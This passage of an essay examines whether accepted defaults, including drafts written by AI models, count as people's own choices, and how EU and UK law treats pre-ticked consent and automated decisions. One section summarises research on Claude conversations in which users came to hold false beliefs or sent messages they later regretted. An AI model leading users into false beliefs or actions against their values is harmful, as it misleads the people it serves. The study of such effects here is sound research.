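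He distinguishes three kinds of case. In the simplest, people already know what they want. Edna, a professor, thinks joining her university's pension plan is a terrific idea but never gets round to signing up. The university starts enrolling staff automatically, and she is glad. Because she had the goal before the university acted, her approval is good evidence that the default suits her.

Other people know what they want but cannot make themselves do it. Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started, quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that many people would admit to such a problem, so Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small, and 70 percent said yes. The survey was small and informal, and people who admit to self-control issues in general have not asked anyone to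 correct a particular choice.

In the remaining cases, people have no clear preference beforehand, or the nudge changes the one they have. Sunstein's example is Mary, whose employer enrols her in a cheap "Bronze" health plan with limited cover. She prefers it and doesn't want to switch. If her employer had enrolled her in the expensive "Gold" plan instead, she would have preferred that and not wanted to switch. Sunstein accepts that her approval cannot settle which plan should be the default.

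### The circularity problem

Mary's case shows a circularity in using satisfaction to defend a default. If a default shapes the preference by which people later judge it, their satisfaction cannot vindicate it. For the tenant, the argument runs as follows:

1. The assistant's draft accepts the increase, and the tenant is content to pay £950. They like being on good terms with the landlord.
2. If the draft had contested the increase, the landlord would have settled for £930, and the tenant would have been just as content. They would have been proud of standing up for themselves.
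3. The tenant's contentment is therefore no reason to think that accepting was better for them than contesting.
4. Nor does it show that the tenant, rather than whoever set the default, chose between the two letters.

The second step is a claim about what would have happened, so nobody can check it for a single tenant. But a company could test it on a group by randomly assigning tenants an accepting or a contesting draft, as in the experiment on outcomes, and asking them a month later whether they are glad of the letter. If 90 percent of those with the accepting draft and 88 percent of those with the contesting one say yes, at least 78 percent of tenants would have been glad of whichever letter they got, since at most 10 percent would have disliked the first and 12 percent the second. The 90 percent approval would then hardly help to justify the accepting draft. If only 40 percent of those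 with the contesting draft said yes, at least half of all tenants would have been glad of the acceptance but not of the challenge, and their approval would be a real reason to prefer accepting.

Requiring later approval still rules out some defaults. Sunstein imagines Gretchen, who happily eats high-calorie meals at work until the cafeteria puts salad and fruit in front, and then happily eats those instead. If she had hated the salad, the new arrangement would have failed his standard. Where several defaults would pass, he thinks designers must look directly at people's welfare or find out what informed people pick when they choose for themselves. For the tenant, that might mean weighing the £240-a-year difference between the two rents against a small risk of losing the flat. If the tenant would be content either way, the default-setter is likely to be the one who decides how much that risk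 matters.

Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, replies that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of their standard, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. Collins, in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes part of Sugden's reply about Thomas, a patient in another of Sunstein's examples. Thomas is unsure about an operation and follows his doctor's advice, whichever way it goes. Sugden objects that, on Sunstein's reading, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision can be said to make him better off by his own judgement. He thinks the doctor has directed Thomas's attention to the operation's benefits, rather than changed what Thomas prefers. The same may be true of the tenant, since one draft brings to mind the friendly landlord and the other the money. If so, asking whether they are glad of the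 letter partly measures which of these they have been thinking about.

### Causes and advice

One reply to the circularity problem is that every preference has outside causes. Parents, friends and advertisements shape what people want, and someone who grew up in another city would probably be fond of that city instead. If outside causes stopped a desire from being one's own, nobody would have desires of their own.

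This is right, and it limits what we can conclude from swapping the default. The tenant's contentment is real and their own, even if another letter would have made them equally content, but it is not evidence that they chose between the letters. In the same way, people's fondness for their home town is their own, although they did not choose where to be born.

Some causes of a new preference also give people reasons they can check. Sunstein describes Jonathan, who liked to talk on his phone while driving until vivid warnings changed his mind. He now can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings caused his new preference, but he can defend it by pointing to the danger, which doesn't depend on who warned him. The tenant's new liking for a quiet life gives them no comparable way to tell whether accepting was wise.

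A second reply is that people can take a default as advice and follow it for good reasons. Thomas would have made the opposite decision if his doctor had advised it, but a sensible patient would do the same. If a competent doctor recommends an operation only when it is likely to help, the recommendation is evidence that it will help Thomas. A tenant who knows that the assistant has read the lease and compared local rents can reason in the same way.

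This reply works only when the default depends on the facts, as the doctor's advice depended on Thomas's illness. A draft that accepts every increase, whatever the lease says, gives the tenant no information about their position. A tenant who takes it as advice is mistaken, as some of the employees with the 3 percent pension default may have been. A fairer version of the swap would therefore keep the facts the same and have a coin toss decide the default. Someone who was following the default as advice would lose their reason to do so once they learned about the coin toss.

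People may also defer to reasons without weighing them. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some participants first heard a recording, triggered by a researcher, that they believed was an AI's answer. In 12 of the dilemmas, the answer went against what most people consider right. Participants conformed more when the recording included a sentence or two of justification. They then conformed about as much as other participants did when six actors gave the unpopular answer before or after them. The paper does not clearly explain how it measured conformity, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The result would support the idea that participants were taking advice only if they found the reasons convincing, but a mention of an ethical principle may simply have made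 the answer sound authoritative.

### Approval and regret among Claude's users

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence on whether people stand by what they do with an AI's help. Its researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks: that users would come away with false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were concentrated in personal matters, appearing in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those on software.

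These figures measure what the researchers call disempowerment potential, rather than harm, because they can rarely tell from a transcript what a user values or does afterwards. They compare this to a visit to the doctor. A doctor controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient knows about their illness, so there is always potential for disempowerment, but it becomes actual only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their interest. Similarly, a user may send a breakup message that Claude wrote in full and that expresses exactly what they mean.

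For a similar reason, the researchers distinguish deference from disempowerment. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which another person has authority. The researchers consider deference disempowering when it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic judgements or actions that conflict with the person's values. Gerald Dworkin also allowed that an autonomous person could choose to live at someone else's command. Other philosophers hold that people under such constraints are not autonomous, however freely they entered them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a drawback of this stricter view is that it may recognise as autonomous only the ways of life that a particular theory approves of.

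The study therefore does not measure how much authority passes to Claude. A tenant who sends every letter Claude drafts without reading it has accepted Claude's authority in Simon's sense, but the researchers would not call the tenant disempowered if the letters fit the tenant's values.

The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This doesn't show that users endorsed the results, because they rated the conversation, often before they could know how a message would be received. People who leave ratings may also be unusual. The researchers had no data on how the same users would have rated a different answer, which is the comparison needed to address the circularity problem.

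In about 50 of the conversations that the researchers summarise, users came back after sending partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through. Many regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". This is close to what Gerald Dworkin meant by an influence that is alien to the person. But regret, like satisfaction, can depend on the outcome. Many of these messages had ended in rejection or a worse quarrel, and some of the senders might have been pleased with the same words if they had worked.

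Most users who had come to believe something false, such as an elaborate conspiracy theory, expressed no regret. Among the rated conversations, those with signs of such false beliefs also scored above average, while those with signs that users had acted against their values scored well below average. The approval ratings were therefore least useful where the AI had changed what the user believed, since users who still hold a false belief have no reason to complain about it. Regret is also easy to miss because a user who is angry with Claude may not come back.

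Approval could reinforce itself if companies train models on it. Researchers tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them, on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Choosing its highest-scoring answers did not make such replies much more or less common. This is mildly reassuring about a runaway loop, but it also means that training on approval alone may do little to reduce disempowering replies.

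### Testing whether a choice is one's own

These arguments suggest four tests of whether an accepted default is a person's own choice: whether they knew there was something to decide, could realistically have opted out, would have approved less of the opposite default, and still approve after learning who set it and why. A standard for everyday use has to count most choices by most adults as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody achieves. Some of the four tests, if applied strictly, require ideal autonomy.

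Awareness is the hardest requirement to drop, but general awareness is enough, as it is for consent on Puryear's view. The shop owner needs to know that the coding agent is choosing a payment company, but doesn't need to know how it formats an identifier. If awareness of every detail were required, nobody would own a program, or even a letter, that they had not written themselves.

The way out is easy enough if it takes little effort compared with what is at stake. Nine minutes' work is little for a chance to save £240 a year but a lot for correcting a comma. Frankfurt's willing addict has no way out and still acts of his own free will, so a person can endorse a motive they could not have escaped. But when there is no way out, approval is weaker evidence that the choice is the person's own. The philosopher Jon Elster described "adaptive preferences", which people unconsciously adjust to the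 options they have. A tenant with nowhere else to go may come to think £950 fair because the alternative is too unpleasant to consider.

Requiring that a choice stay the same when the default is swapped is too strict a test for everyday choices. Most people would fail it for the soap they buy, the route they drive and the wording of most of their emails. Someone who would be happy with either of two letters can still decide to accept the first, and someone following good advice ought to change course when the advice changes. The test is better suited to judging default-setters, especially those who cite satisfied users in their defence. It is also useful for checking one's own major decisions. A tenant about to sign a two-year lease could ask for the strongest letter against signing and see whether it is equally persuasive.

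Telling people who set the default, and why, is more informative when they then withdraw their approval than when they keep it. If a tenant approves of the letter until they hear that the letting agency paid for drafts that accept, their approval depended on not knowing. If they still approve, they may have good reasons, or they may just not want to reopen the matter, which could also be why disclosure made so little difference in Loewenstein and colleagues' study of end-of-life care. Disclosure is also far too demanding for every small default, and many of an AI's choices may have no person or reason behind them to disclose. For ordinary purposes, it is enough that the person would not object if they found out, which is close to Christman's first condition and just as hard to verify.

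Later approval carries more weight while the decision is still open. Suppose the tenant finds the assistant's letter a week after it went out, learns that the assistant accepts increases unless told otherwise, and could still withdraw the acceptance with a phone call. If they look up local rents and decide to let the letter stand, they have made their own decision, although the assistant made the first one. If they find the letter a year later, after paying the extra £360, they can approve of the acceptance or regret it, but they can no longer choose what to pay for that year.

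## How does the law treat an accepted default?

Contract and tenancy law determine whether the tenant owed the extra £360, even if the tenant finds the assistant's letter a year later and wishes it had never gone out. Courts and regulators ask separately whether an acceptance binds the person who gave it and whether the company that supplied the output has itself made a decision. The same click can bind the person and also count as a decision by the company.

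### When accepting binds

In *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband eV v Planet49 GmbH* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a box which users must untick to refuse does not produce valid consent. Planet49, an online gaming company, ran a prize draw in 2013 and put a pre-ticked box on the entry page. Anyone who left the tick there allowed the company to set cookies, small files that let it follow what people looked at on its advertising partners' websites. A German consumer federation sued. An appeal court in Frankfurt had accepted the box because users would realise that they could remove the tick.

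The Court relied partly on the wording of EU law, which defined consent as an indication of a person's wishes and so implied doing something. It also reasoned that, in practice, nobody can tell from a tick left in place whether the user agreed or even noticed the box. (An acceptance rate doesn't show this either.) Planet49 also could not rely on the button people pressed to enter the draw, because consent has to relate specifically to the data use in question.

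The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must give it through a statement or a "clear affirmative action". Under the preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. This is stricter than Simmons's account of tacit consent, under which a board member can agree by saying nothing.

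Planet49's page also had an empty box, which people had to tick to enter the prize draw. By ticking it, they agreed to advertising from the company's partners. A link opened a list of 57 partners, and if people did not strike off enough names, Planet49 itself chose up to 30. The German court had not asked whether consent is free when it is a condition of entry, so the CJEU did not decide the point. An active tick can therefore still include consent to choices the company makes, much as a tenant who clicks "Send" accepts whatever the draft assumes.

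The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 has a comparable rule, which requires a trader to get the consumer's express consent to any charge on top of the main price. If an online shop adds a €15 warranty through a pre-ticked box, the customer can claim the €15 back. The directive also requires an order button to state plainly that pressing it means paying, and an order placed through an unclear button does not bind the consumer. Home rentals fall outside the directive, so neither rule would help the tenant.

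Ordinary contract law is much less demanding. In the English case *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which excluded the usual warranties. The machine did not work, but the court held her to the form. Courts often hold people to a click on "I agree" in the same way if the website gave reasonable notice of the terms. In *Specht v Netscape* (2002), however, an American appeals court refused to enforce terms that people could see only by scrolling down past the download button. Legislation also limits the effect of unread terms. The German civil code, which the CJEU quoted in *Planet49*, makes standard terms ineffective if they unreasonably disadvantage the other side, contrary to good faith.

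The difference is partly justified. Planet49 wanted the consent and had ticked the box in advance, so it is fair for the company to bear the risk of a misunderstanding. The landlord did not write the draft and cannot know that nobody read it. Contract law therefore generally goes by what a letter would mean to a reasonable recipient. This reasoning works less well for the cigarette machine, because the seller wrote the small print.

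English contract law does not normally treat silence as acceptance, but this rule gives little protection to a tenant whose AI assistant will accept a landlord's offer at six o'clock unless the tenant stops it. The landlord receives an express acceptance even though the tenant said nothing to the assistant. A court would probably have to ask whether the tenant had authorised the assistant to accept, or had made it appear authorised.

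### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on people. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

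The leading case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and pointed out that its clients made the actual decisions.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, SCHUFA argued that it had no formal authority over the loan. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU looked at something closer to real authority. The German court that referred the case said that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

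The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ an explanation of how it reached the score, and the lender could not have given one because it generally would not know. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a later case the CJEU added that companies must explain the procedure they actually applied. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer.

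A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that the result depended heavily on the German court's description of what lenders do. That description is in effect an acceptance rate, meaning how often lenders follow the score, so it does not show how many applicants a bank would have refused without the score. This matters less if the aim is to give people an explanation, because applicants who would have been refused anyway also have an interest in knowing how the bank judged them. But it means that the term "decision" in this judgment does not measure how many outcomes the agency changed.

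Another odd consequence of the test is that the same score can be a decision when one bank follows it closely and mere information when another treats it as one item among many. The agency's legal position thus depends on its clients' habits, which it can ask about but might not control.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer reviews, and had shut some out permanently. Uber has appealed.

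### What makes a human's involvement meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee press a button to approve each decision. European regulators anticipated this in their 2017 guidelines, which require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review" (quoted in Rijo).

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that on 5 February 2026 the UK replaced a general prohibition on significant decisions of this kind with permission subject to safeguards. Companies must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data,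 such as health records.

The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. An official who could reject results but never looks at them would be enough to pass this test, while a lender in the same position would fail the ordinary one. The weaker test roughly corresponds to formal authority and the ordinary test to real authority. Ministers can also declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

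The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has proposed more detailed criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome, with the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
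- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

A person should check every decision before the company applies it. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits and a human looks at a case only if the customer complains. The ICO classes the original decision as solely automated, even though the customer can object afterwards.

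*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is still draft guidance, which the ICO intends to use in preparing a statutory code. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This is unsurprising, since whether someone really reviewed the decision is the hardest criterion to verify. The ICO wants organisations to record how the reviewer took part, but a log of approvals looks the same whether or not the reviewer read anything.

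### The ability to override under the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies build certain systems. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to the law firm William Fry, under European Commission guidelines this category includes a credit-scoring model whether the lender built it or a third party supplied it.

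The provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Awareness may not help much, since warnings had mixed results in the experiments on autocomplete and medical decisions. Article 14 also does not limit how much harder overriding may be than accepting. If "Confirm" takes one click but "Change" requires a written case to a manager, people can still override the system but are discouraged from doing so. Arguably, nobody can oversee a system "effectively" under those conditions, but the article does not settle this.

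Article 14 requires people to confirm a system's result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border control.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act shortly before then to postpone them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Proposals to change the GDPR were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

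### A clerk who approves a score

Suppose a lender's clerk handles 240 loan applications in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes. For each one, the screen shows a credit agency's score and a proposed answer, and the clerk presses "Confirm" or "Change". If a proper review takes ten minutes, the clerk can review at most 48 applications, even if confirming the other 192 takes no time.

If the clerk accepts the default and a loan agreement follows, the agreement normally binds the lender even if the clerk never opened the file. Signing the agreement binds the applicant in much the same way. But a pre-ticked box on the application form would not count as the explicit consent that the GDPR requires when a company relies on consent for a fully automated decision.

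Who made the decision depends on what the clerk does.

| What the clerk does | Is the lender's decision solely automated? | Has the agency made a decision under SCHUFA? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything unread | Yes | Yes, if low scores nearly always lead to refusal |
| Reviews 48 and confirms 192 unread | Yes, for the 192 | Probably, if refusals still follow the score |
| Reviews every application with power to change the answer | No | Only if the reviews still draw strongly on the score |

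The middle column follows the ICO's draft, and the last column follows the CJEU. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Brexit.

The lender and the agency can both have made a decision about the same loan, so finding that the agency decided does not release the lender, and the applicant can question both companies. Careful review by the lender's clerk might not change the agency's legal position. If the clerk reads every file and exercises judgment but still refuses nearly every low scorer, the score may still have played a determining role.

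### What the rules leave open for everyday assistants

Most of the choices an assistant fills in fall outside these rules. A coding agent that picks Stripe to handle a shop's payments, for example, has not made a decision about a person. But if the agent also builds a checkout page with a €15 warranty already ticked, a customer who leaves it ticked and pays can claim the €15 back from the shop, even if the shop's owner never noticed the box.

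The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), takes a similar line on agents that deal with customers. Its summary of *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells businesses that if an agent they use does something illegal, "you are responsible". The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that this holds even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A letting agency, for example, could not blame its software supplier if its chatbot misled tenants about their rights. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. It also addresses businesses that use agents with customers, which is a different situation from a tenant whose own assistant writes to the landlord.

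The ICO's draft might also cover the tenant's assistant for another reason. In one of its examples, a video service recommends programmes based on what a person has watched. The ICO calls the recommendation a solely automated decision, even though the viewer can watch something else. It falls outside the rules only because its effect is usually too small. By the same reasoning, an assistant that wrote an acceptance based on its analysis of a tenant's finances and temperament might be making a decision about the tenant, and the ICO lists access to housing among the things that can make an effect significant. But the tenant, unlike the viewer, reads the output and sends it in their own name. The ICO does not say whether sending it would count as human involvement, and its criteria of training and authority suit an employee better than a customer.

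An assistant that sends the letter without showing it to the tenant fits the rules more easily, since no human takes part and the rent goes up. The system must still have a "controller", the party that determines why and how it uses personal data. It is unclear whether this is the company that runs the assistant, the company that trained the model, or someone else. Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the ICO asked for evidence on who counts as controller for AI agents. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising that also covers agents acting for consumers, the ICO finds that such agents create no new data protection requirements and that organisations cannot pass their responsibility to an agent.

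Agents that shop for people also weaken the reasoning behind Planet49. The Court required an active step because no one can tell what a user wants from a tick left in place. If an agent ticks an empty box to get through a checkout, the website's operator sees a clear affirmative action, but the user may know no more about it than the people who overlooked Planet49's pre-ticked box. Whether the agent's tick is the user's consent depends on what the user told the agent beforehand, which the operator usually cannot see.
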